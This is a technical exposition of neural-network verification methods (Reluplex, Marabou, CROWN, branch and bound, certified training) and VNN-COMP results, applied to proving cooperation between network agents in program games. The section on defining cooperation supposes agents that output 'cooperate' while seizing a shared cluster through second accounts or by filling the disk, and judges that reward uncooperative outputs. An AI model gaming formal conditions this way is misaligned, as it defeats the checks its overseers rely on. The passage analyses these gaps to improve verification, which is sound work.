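One could try to cover the whole region with small boxes and prove local robustness in each. A box of radius 0.1 has sides of length 0.2, so five boxes cover the interval from 0 to 1, 25 cover the unit square, and 5^d cover the unit cube in d dimensions. Fewer are not enough, because each box has volume 0.2^d and the cube has volume 1.

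| Dimensions | Boxes of side 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 2 (the example) | 25 |
| 5 (an ACAS Xu network) | 3,125 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |
| 784 (a handwritten digit) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

Covering d dimensions takes 5^d certificates, so a computer that produced a million per second would need three years for 20 dimensions. Halving the radius would raise the number of certificates to 10^d.

A complete cover still wouldn't prove conditional cooperation. Each certificate shows only that A's decision is constant within a box, so someone would have to check that the decision is right for the counterparts in that box. Some boxes would have no certificate because A's decision changes within them. In the example, the line between cooperation and defection passes through several of the 25 boxes, which would need further splitting.

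The count 5^d is specific to this method. A verifier can also check the whole region in a single query. Network A has only two ReLU units, each either on or off, so there are at most four cases to check, and a complete verifier would quickly return a counterexample such as (0.6, 1).

### Defining cooperation

The example assumes that "cooperate" has a definite meaning, that s reflects what B will do, and that the possible counterparts are known, none of which a verifier can supply.

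Game theory starts with a list of actions. Duclaux and colleagues, for instance, fix a finite set of actions and require every program to output one of them. They also note that the programs in their proofs don't refer to payoffs. The proofs are about the labels for these actions, so someone has to specify which behavior each label stands for.

An agent built on a language model outputs text and tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as to send an email or make a payment. A verification query about such an agent needs a condition Ψ that is either true or false of each possible output. Suppose two agents share a computing cluster, and cooperating means leaving half of it to the other agent. The simplest Ψ is that the agent outputs the word "cooperate". This is easy to state formally, but an agent could output the word and still take the whole cluster, so this Ψ is useless unless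 some mechanism then limits the agent to half.

Ψ could instead refer to the cluster's log and require the agent's account to use no more than half of the machine time. An agent could satisfy this rule and still run jobs through a second account or fill the shared disk. The designers could add a clause for each trick they think of, but the proof would cover only those clauses.

A third approach is to train another network as a judge and count an output as cooperative if the judge scores it above a threshold. This condition would be precise and would cover cases that nobody had listed. But the proof would establish only that the output scores above the threshold, and the judge may give high scores to some outputs that aren't cooperative.

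Cooperation, like the cat in Albarghouthi's example, is hard to define mathematically. Unlike local robustness, a cooperation condition can't use the network's own answer as the standard, because it concerns the effect on somebody else. One could define cooperation by that effect, but the query would then have to include a model of the cluster and its users, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

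Real agents also have more than two options. Critch and colleagues consider a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defecting and does more harm. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2. If both players encroach, each gets 0. They sketch a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can prove only mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. They leave open how to build it with bounded searches, because the search for mutual defection must account for the failure of the search for mutual cooperation. On the shared cluster, an agent can take any share from half to everything. The rule "cooperate if the counterpart cooperates" doesn't determine how to respond to an agent that takes 60%.

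### Describing one network to another

A's move can depend on B only through the description e(B). Suppose B cooperates with A, B′ defects, and the two have the same description. A must make the same move against both, so it either gets exploited by B′ or fails to cooperate with B. To satisfy both conditions, A therefore needs a faithful encoding, meaning that any two networks with the same description make the same move against A.

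Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about encodings that are not faithful. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the counterpart but takes whatever action the player wants. Then program equilibria without randomisation lead only to Nash equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means mutual defection. The two-number description in the example has this weakness if somebody can build a defector with a score of 0.9. That network would exploit A no matter what a verifier had proved about A.

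A complete list of B's weights and biases describes B accurately, but A may be unable to read it. An ordinary first layer has at least one weight for every input, so A would need more parameters than B to read them all. B would also need more parameters than A, which is impossible if A has more than B. Lin and colleagues describe this as a loop in which each network has to grow to read the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out more generally that at least one of the two models must take an input with at least as many parameters as the model itself has, whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs. A network can avoid the contradiction by using the same weights on each part of its input, but it still has to process the whole list.

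The same network also has many descriptions. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) describes two ways to change the weights without changing the function. One is to reorder the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by some factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. In the example, 0.1 × ReLU(20s − 10) always equals ReLU(2s − 1). An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units, so reordering alone gives it about 10³⁸⁷ descriptions if no two units in a layer are identical.

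The distance between two networks' descriptions is therefore a poor measure of how differently the networks behave. Reordering B's units can change its description greatly without changing its behavior, while the small change that produced B′ turned a cooperator into a defector. A proof of local robustness around one list of weights may cover the defector but not most of the other descriptions of B.

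Researchers have built several kinds of metanetwork, a network that takes another network's weights as input. Some have layers designed to respect the reordering of units. Others, which *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* also describes, turn the network being read into a graph, with a node for each neuron and a link for each weight. They apply the same calculation at every node, so one metanetwork can read networks of different sizes. Given this work, Lin and colleagues' conclusion that there is no viable way for a network to learn to read another's weights is too strong. They have language models write policies as readable code instead, as does *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

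*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) proves that several of these designs are equally expressive and that such networks are universal, meaning they can approximate any function in a broad class. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that universality results rest on assumptions about the input weights and fail in some settings. Even where they hold, they show only that a good reader exists. Training may not find it, and a reader that is right about most networks may still be wrong about the one player 2 submits.

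Another option is to describe B by its responses to a list of test inputs, or probes. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when a network's outputs and internal activity on these probes are enough to identify its function. Identification requires some restriction on what B can be. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player whose counterpart sees only its behaviour on test inputs can behave differently on every other input. The most informative probe would be e(A), since B's response to it is B's move, but A would then again rely on a point statement.

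### Choosing the class of counterparts

Both class claims depend on which networks 𝓑 contains. Duclaux and colleagues assume a finite set of programs that always halt against one another and that includes the always-cooperate and always-defect programs. Cooper and colleagues compare a program only with alternatives that halt against the counterpart with probability 1, and restrict programs that might avoid halting for strategic reasons. Feed-forward networks always halt, but that doesn't determine which of them belong in 𝓑.

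A verifier could most easily handle the class of all networks with one fixed layout and weights between −1 and 1, because this class is a box in weight space. For a counterpart the size of an ACAS Xu network, the box has 13,305 dimensions, and covering it with boxes of side 0.2 would take 10^13,305 of them. The class also excludes any network with an extra layer, which player 2 might be free to add. The class of all programs that halt is too broad, because it includes the contrarian, against which no halting player can satisfy both conditions. The networks that people would actually train lie between these two classes, but no formula defines them.

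A short list of possible counterparts is much easier to check. If the rules require each player to choose from a public register of 1,000 networks, both claims for A can be settled without a verifier by running A once and the counterpart once for each entry, which takes 2,000 runs. But the result is useful only if something prevents the players from submitting a network that isn't on the register.

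The two claims can cover different classes. To deter defection, A must be unexploitable over everything that player 2 could submit, but conditional cooperation only has to cover the counterparts that player 1 hopes to cooperate with. A can therefore defect against every description outside some small, recognisable class, much as FairBot defects against code that it can't analyse. A is then unexploitable outside that class, so player 1 needs proofs only for the networks inside it. However, A also defects against every cooperator outside the class.

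## How verifiers prove a property of a network

Running a network settles a claim about a single input, but a claim about a set of inputs needs a different kind of proof. Such proofs are possible for ReLU networks because each unit is either on and passes its number through, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is an affine function. Linear programming, a standard way to find values that satisfy linear equations and inequalities, can then quickly determine whether any input in a box breaks the condition.

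A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of these combinations. Albarghouthi divides the methods into constraint-based ones, which solve a system of constraints exactly, and abstraction-based ones, which approximate the network's outputs for an entire set of inputs. Reluplex began as a constraint-based method and alpha-beta-CROWN as an abstraction-based one, though today's tools use techniques from both.

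### Reluplex

Reluplex proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. For instance, to prove that an output stays below 0.5, it searches for an input that makes the output at least 0.5. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The weighted sums between layers are then linear equations, and the limits on the network's inputs and outputs are linear inequalities, which leaves the relation between each unit's two variables as the only nonlinear constraint.

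Reluplex ignores these links at first and uses the simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programming, to satisfy the other constraints. Simplex picks a variable that is outside its limits, moves it back inside, and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on can move far enough to help, the constraints have no solution. Once the linear constraints hold, Reluplex looks for units whose two variables don't match and repairs them by changing one of the two. A repair may push another variable outside its limits, so the process repeats.

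Katz and colleagues work through an example on their toy network, whose two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The verifier checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | Input | Unit 1 in | Unit 1 out | Unit 2 in | Unit 2 out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the output to its lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
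| Make the units add up to the output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair unit 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Match the input to unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Match unit 2 to the input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, every equation holds and both units are consistent, so 0.5 is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without checking the on and off cases separately.

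Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. After five repairs to the same unit, a number that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the query into two cases. In one, the unit is on and its two variables are equal. In the other, it is off and its output is zero. Reluplex may split each case again. If the linear constraints are contradictory in every case, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

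Two techniques reduce the number of cases. The first is to tighten the limits on variables during the search. If a split shows that the number entering another unit must be positive, that unit is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others. The second is to trace a contradiction back to the split that caused it. If Reluplex is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

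For the ACAS Xu property about a slow and distant aircraft, the 41 successful proofs took 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total. This is a lot of work for such small networks, but the verifier examined only a tiny fraction of the possible cases individually. The maximum depth of each search averaged 47 splits, out of a possible 300.

### What Marabou added

Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex and has since replaced it. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, leaves Reluplex out of a comparison of complete verifiers for this reason. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe how much the tool has changed from the original.

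Marabou differs most from Reluplex in how it repairs violated units. Reluplex fixes one unit at a time, even if this leaves others violated. Marabou's current default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up the violations across all units and tries to reduce the total to zero, at which point it has found a counterexample. If it has to split, it chooses the unit with the largest estimated effect on the total.

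Marabou also uses the structure of the network to calculate limits on every unit's value, layer by layer, each time it reaches a new case. By default it does this with the CROWN method, which is also the basis of alpha-beta-CROWN. Reluplex tightened limits too, but from individual equations rather than the structure of the whole network.

The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and maximum functions, while version 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear function. It can divide a query among several processors, either by dividing the input set or by splitting on units. By default, it divides the input set only if the network has ten inputs or fewer. Marabou can also write a certificate for a completed proof. The certificate is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers for each final case. Multiplying the linear constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation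 that cannot hold within the variables' limits. A separate program can check this contradiction without repeating the search.

### The worst case

No verifier is known to be fast on every query. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-complete question or shown that none exists.

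The argument starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. If one can turn any such formula into a verification query of similar size, verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, do this with a single hidden layer. Each of the v variables becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. The output is

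y = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

The first sum has one term for each variable, and the second has one for each clause. The number sⱼ is the sum of the three parts of clause j, with x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. For "A or not-B or C", sⱼ = a + (1 − b) + c.

Each bracket in the first sum equals the distance between xᵢ and ½, which is at most ½ and reaches ½ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, so it can only reduce y. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, a clause contributes 0 if at least one of its parts is true and 1 if none is. So y reaches v/2 if and only if the formula can be satisfied. A proof that y stays below v/2 shows that no assignment satisfies the formula, and any counterexample is an assignment that does.

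The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, gives VNN-COMP entrants 100 random formulas in nearly this form. Its networks have one hidden layer with two units for each variable and one for each clause, but use separate outputs for the two sums. The largest formulas have 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. Because the right answers are known in advance, the benchmark can reveal when a verifier gives a wrong one.

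Sälzer and Lange devised their construction partly because the original proof had gaps. Katz and colleagues had used a group of units that was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between. They also hadn't shown that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, which is necessary for a computer to check it quickly. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts of the proof, so the result still holds.

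They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The same is true if every weight and bias must be one of three values: a negative number, zero or a positive number. But with a fixed cap on the number of ReLU units, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the query. The difficulty comes from having many units that could each be on or off.

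NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries, and a trained network need not resemble one built to encode a logic puzzle. No known method is fast on every query, but NP-completeness doesn't prove that the time must grow exponentially.

### Intervals and straight lines

The abstraction-based family starts from limits on values instead of individual candidates for a counterexample. A small network can illustrate all of its stages:

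f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is that f(x) is positive for every x in the range. If x described a counterpart and a positive output meant cooperation, the property would mean that the network cooperates with every counterpart in the range. The property is true because the output is 0.1 for x up to −0.5, rises steadily to 0.6 at x = 0, and stays there.

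The simplest form of bound propagation gives each unit an interval. The first unit's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value of f consistent with these intervals is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so they don't prove the property. This bound is too loose because the method treats the two units as independent. The first unit outputs 0 only if x is at most −0.5, and the second outputs 1 only if x = 1, so the two can't happen together.

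CROWN keeps track of how the units depend on the input by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain the method and the improvements that led to alpha-beta-CROWN. Suppose the number z entering a unit lies between l and u. If l is at least zero the unit is always on, and if u is at most zero it is always off. In both cases it is already linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and CROWN uses two lines that enclose its output:

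αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find a lower limit on the output, it replaces each unit by its lower line if the unit has a positive weight in the expression so far, and by its upper line if the weight is negative. It then writes the numbers entering those units in terms of the previous layer, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the true output. Its minimum over a box is easy to find because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

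In the example, the first unit has a positive weight and gets the line α(x + 0.5). The second has a negative weight, and its upper line is 0.5(x + 1). This gives

f(x) ≥ α(x + 0.5) − 0.5(x + 1) + 0.1 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.4.

The bound depends on the choice of slope. With α = 0 the minimum is −0.9, no better than the intervals give. With α = 1 it is −0.4, and with α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and leave −0.15. The variant α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each slope in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

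No slope gives a bound above −0.15. At x = −0.5, the upper line allows the second unit to output 0.25 when it really outputs 0, and that error is enough to make the bound negative. A better bound requires splitting the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound keeps a list of unsettled cases. It calculates a lower bound for each, discards the cases whose bound is positive, and splits the others by fixing one more unstable unit as on or off.

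For f, it is enough to split on the second unit, which switches at x = 0. If x is at least 0, both units are on and f(x) = (x + 0.5) − x + 0.1 = 0.6. If x is negative, the second unit is off and f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. So f is positive in both cases, which proves the property. The first unit is still unstable in the second case, but the bound holds whether that unit is on or off.

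Here each case is a shorter range of x. Deeper in a network, a split usually cuts the set of inputs at an angle, with a condition such as x − y ≥ 0, so the remaining inputs no longer form a box. CROWN takes its minimum over the whole box, so it may return a low value from an input outside the case. Older verifiers avoided this by running a linear programming solver on every case, which enforces the conditions but is slow.

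The β in β-CROWN is a multiplier that builds the condition into the bound. Suppose the verifier splits f on the first unit instead and considers the case x + 0.5 ≥ 0, with the same upper line for the second unit as before. The bound becomes

f(x) ≥ (x + 0.5) − 0.5(x + 1) + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1.

Over the whole range, this bound falls to −0.4 at x = −1, but that point is outside the case. β-CROWN subtracts β(x + 0.5) from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. Inside the case, x + 0.5 is not negative, so the subtraction can only lower the bound, which remains valid. Outside the case, x + 0.5 is negative, so the subtraction can raise the bound there, including at x = −1. With β = 0.5, the bound is −0.15 over the whole range, so its minimum rises from −0.4 to −0.15.

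This still doesn't prove the property, so the choice of unit to split matters too. The verifier could make this split work by recalculating the second unit's limits. Since x is now at least −0.5, the upper line is lower and the bound rises to 0.1. Wang and colleagues adjust the limits on the inner layers together with the slopes and multipliers, so they can get tighter bounds than a linear programming solver that keeps those limits fixed.

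These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. Wang and colleagues compared their verifier with an older one that uses linear programming but chooses splits by the same rule. They ran both on 100 queries about a classifier of small colour photographs, allowing an hour per query.

| | Linear programming | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
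| Average time | 2,368 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Average number of cases | 1,021 | 509,609 |
| Queries that ran out of time | 36% | 6% |

β-CROWN got through about 2,250 cases per second, and the older verifier took more than two seconds for each case. The figures for the older verifier come from its own developers, so some of the gap may be due to different computers. A better rule for choosing splits roughly halved β-CROWN's average time again, to 118 seconds.

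Alpha-beta-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP repeatedly, combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one later addition, which removes parts of a case that the verifier has already shown to be safe. This cut the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

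### Which configurations are complete

All these methods are sound in theory, but the same tool can be complete in one configuration and incomplete in another. Without splitting, intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are all incomplete, as the bound of −0.15 for a true property shows. SuperSimple, the basic VNN-COMP entrant, does not use splitting.

Splitting alone does not make CROWN complete. Suppose a verifier splits both units of f but keeps the original range for x. One of the four cases has the first unit off and the second on, which would require x < −0.5 and x ≥ 0. No input satisfies both conditions, but CROWN doesn't use them, so it calculates f as 0 − x + 0.1 over the original range and reports a minimum of −0.9. The verifier has no units left to split, so the query remains unsettled.

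β-CROWN can detect that this case is empty. It has one multiplier for each split, and by increasing both of them together it can push the lower bound as high as it likes. Only an empty case allows that. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. CROWN with splitting becomes complete as well if a linear programming solver checks for empty cases.

| Configuration, for ReLU networks | Complete? |
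|---|---|
| Intervals, CROWN or α-CROWN without splits | no |
| CROWN with splits on units | no |
| CROWN with splits and a linear programming check | yes |
| β-CROWN with splits | yes |
| β-CROWN with splits, stopped early | no |
| Reluplex | yes |
| Marabou with its default search | yes |

The guarantee depends on the ReLU having two straight pieces, which leave nothing to approximate once a verifier has split every unstable unit. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, have no straight pieces, so splitting tightens the approximation but never makes it exact. Marabou therefore handles smooth functions in a separate mode that refines its approximation step by step.

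If a complete verifier runs out of time, the bounds it has calculated are still valid. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early to get a good incomplete verifier.

### Why wide input sets are harder

Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one ACAS Xu input at five different radii. The time that Reluplex needed rose steeply:

| Radius | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
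| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

A radius ten times as large took about 2,400 times as long, for the same network and the same kind of property.

One reason is that a wider set makes more units unstable. If x ranges only from 0.2 to 1, both units of f are always on, and f(x) = 0.6 without approximation. If x ranges from −0.4 to 1, the second unit is unstable, and if x ranges from −1 to 1, both are.

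The lines also fit worse as the range grows. For a unit whose input runs from −r to r, the upper line is r/2 above the true value at zero. With the best slope, CROWN's lower bound for f is 0.05 on the range from −0.6 to 0.6, which proves the property without a split. The bound falls to −0.15 on the range from −1 to 1 and to −4.65 on the range from −10 to 10, although the true minimum is 0.1 on all three ranges. These errors accumulate in a deeper network because loose limits in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes more units unstable there and loosens their lines.

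Each additional unstable unit can then double the number of cases. Twenty unstable units allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. One split is enough to settle f on any range because f has only two units. In larger networks, a verifier may have to fix dozens of units before the bounds become positive.

Conditional cooperation and unexploitability are harder to verify this way than local robustness. A local robustness query can use a small radius, and if the proof fails, the radius can be reduced. Conditional cooperation and unexploitability are claims about a class of counterparts, so the proof must cover every description in the class, which usually takes far too many small boxes.

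### Certified training

The difficulty of a proof depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. Consider

g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)).

This network has its two units one after the other instead of side by side, but it gives the same output as f for every x. Intervals are now enough to prove the property. The inner unit outputs between 0 and 1.5, so the outer unit's input lies between −1 and 0.5. The outer unit therefore outputs between 0 and 0.5, and g lies between 0.1 and 0.6. This range is exact, and computing it takes only a few additions and no splits.

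Rewriting a network can also make the same property harder to prove. ReLUSplitter, a program that supplies one of the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks, does this by increasing the number of unstable units without changing the function the network computes.

Certified training tries to produce networks that are easy to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training instead reduces the highest loss that the bounds allow. For an image, it calculates intervals for all the label scores over a box around that image. It then computes the loss as if the correct label's score were at the bottom of its interval and every other score were at the top. Calculating intervals takes only simple arithmetic, so the training program can work out how each weight affects this loss and adjust the weights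 to reduce it. Over many rounds, this produces weights that keep the intervals narrow.

The method has several versions. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks with the same layout trained in three ways: normally, with intervals, and with more flexible sets. A newer method, MTL-IBP, mixes the worst-case loss from intervals with the loss on altered images that an attack has found. The attack loss is less pessimistic because it comes from images that exist, whereas the worst case in the intervals may be impossible.

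That pessimism is why accuracy falls. Training on intervals would penalise f for a possible output of −0.9, even though its output never falls below 0.1. Training therefore avoids many such weights that are harmless but hard to verify, some of which would have given better answers. Accuracy falls further as the radius grows. Ladner and colleagues report on networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP to classify small colour photographs. One network trained with a radius of 2/255, where 255 is the full range of brightness, labels 84% of unaltered test images correctly. A network with the same layout trained with a radius of 8/255 labels only 57% correctly. Even with this training, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 queries about these networks within 1,000 seconds each.

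A player who submits a network to a game between programs could train it in a similar way, with a cooperation condition in place of the correct label. That would make the condition easier to prove but make the network somewhat worse at its other tasks.

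## What has been certified so far

VNN-COMP runs its entrants on the same networks and properties, so its results are a useful record of what verifiers can prove. In 2026, 13 tools competed on two sets of benchmarks. A benchmark is a group of related verification queries, such as checking local robustness around each of 200 images. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 queries about 467 networks.

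### The rules

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query. The limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, though two benchmarks went over. ACAS Xu allows 116 seconds for each of its 186 queries, while safeNLP, a benchmark about sentences, allows 20 seconds for each of its 1,080. The tools run on rented Amazon machines, and each team can choose among three types that cost the same. The eight highest-ranked tools all used a machine with 32 processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

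A correct answer within the time limit earns the same points regardless of speed. To rank the tools, the organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much towards the ranking as one with 1,080.

### The results

Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
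|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition, as it had every year since 2021, and settled 94% of the queries. Vibecheck, which was written by an AI system, finished close behind. SuperSimple, which never splits a query into cases, still settled 46%.

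The 94% figure depends heavily on which queries the proposers chose, so it doesn't mean that alpha-beta-CROWN could settle 94% of queries about arbitrary networks. SafeNLP, whose networks are tiny, supplies 1,080 queries, almost a third of the track. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080, and without them its rate would be 91%.

Proposers also filter their queries. For two photograph benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images for which the CROWN method could prove robustness without any splitting, so SuperSimple, which relies on that method, proved none of the 400 remaining queries. On a malware detection benchmark, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes easy proofs, along with every image for which a standard attack had found a counterexample.

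One benchmark fixes the mixture of easy and hard queries in advance. Konstantin Kaulen sorted the 60,000 queries about networks from certified training by how long alpha-beta-CROWN took on each, and picked 60. Alpha-beta-CROWN had already failed to settle 18 of these within 1,000 seconds. In the competition it settled 38 of the 60, or 63%, but a different mixture would have given a different rate.

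Some proposers also adapt the networks. A benchmark about database software uses networks that predict where a record is stored. The original software has a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. This tree was difficult or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace it.

Alpha-beta-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. This doesn't seem to have made them easy for the tool, since the team's vision transformers account for 77 of the 209 queries that it failed to settle correctly. Of those 209 queries, 206 are about networks that take images as input.

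### What the benchmarks claim

The benchmarks also differ in what a proof would establish. The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on seven of them.

| Benchmark | Claim | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | local robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | local robustness | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
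| Vision transformers | local robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | local robustness | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | input-output rules | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve | safety in every state within limits | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | one label for a whole box of sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every VGGNet16 query but left more than a third of the vision transformer queries unresolved, even though VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

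### Images

The vision transformers belong to the same family of networks as today's language models. Their proposers chose them because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simple feed-forward networks. Full-sized transformers were too hard to verify, so they used only two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed affine map once training ends. The two networks classify about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. The queries allow each colour value in an image to change by up to 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

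An entrant called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, many in about a second, but these proofs may not be sound. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and an unsound proof on this one would rarely be caught because the proposers had removed nearly all the false properties they could find.

The input sets for image networks are usually small. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, concerns a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly while it views an object, by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries, but a real robot's camera would move outside that range almost at once.

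In a traffic sign benchmark, the allowed change in brightness ranges from 1 to 15 steps out of 255. The benchmark's networks are binarised, so most of their weights can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 and did not resolve the other nine.

### VGGNet16

VGGNet16 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection. Its 18 queries differ in how many pixel values may change, from one to all 150,528.

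A query about a single pixel value covers only a line segment in the space of images. Most of the network's ReLU units probably stay on or off along the whole segment, leaving few cases to check. The verifier still has to pass its bounds through the entire network, which is an achievement at this size, but such a proof provides little information about how the network handles realistic changes to a photograph.

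Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved the same 15, and Vibecheck proved those and one more. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many pixel values may change in each query, or by how much. The times rise towards the end of the list, possibly because the later queries let more pixels change. If so, the three slow proofs are the most impressive in the benchmark, but even a query that lets every pixel change covers a small set of inputs if each pixel can change only slightly.

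### Aircraft and other controlled systems

Each ACAS Xu query pairs a network with a rule about its advice over ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Four of the ten rules apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

Cersyve goes further, because its input set is the entire state space of a controlled system, within fixed limits. The state is a list of two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. A network called a safety certificate marks some of the states as safe, and the verifier has to prove two properties for every state within the limits:

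- every state that the certificate marks as safe obeys the system's safety constraint;
- from a marked state, the controller always takes the system to another marked state.

If both properties hold and the system starts in a marked state, it stays safe forever, so a proof about one step covers runs of any length. A player in a game with many moves could use the same kind of argument to avoid checking every possible history, as long as a few numbers capture everything relevant about the past.

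Each network contains both the controller and a model of the system's motion, so the proof applies to the real system only if that model is accurate. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved six of the 12 queries and refuted the other six.

Verifiers can certify claims about a whole region here because the region has so few dimensions. A benchmark of artificial networks with two inputs supports this explanation. Its networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and every query covers the full square in which both inputs run from −2 to 2. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 32 queries. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the square into smaller pieces until its bounds are tight, which is infeasible with 3,072 inputs.

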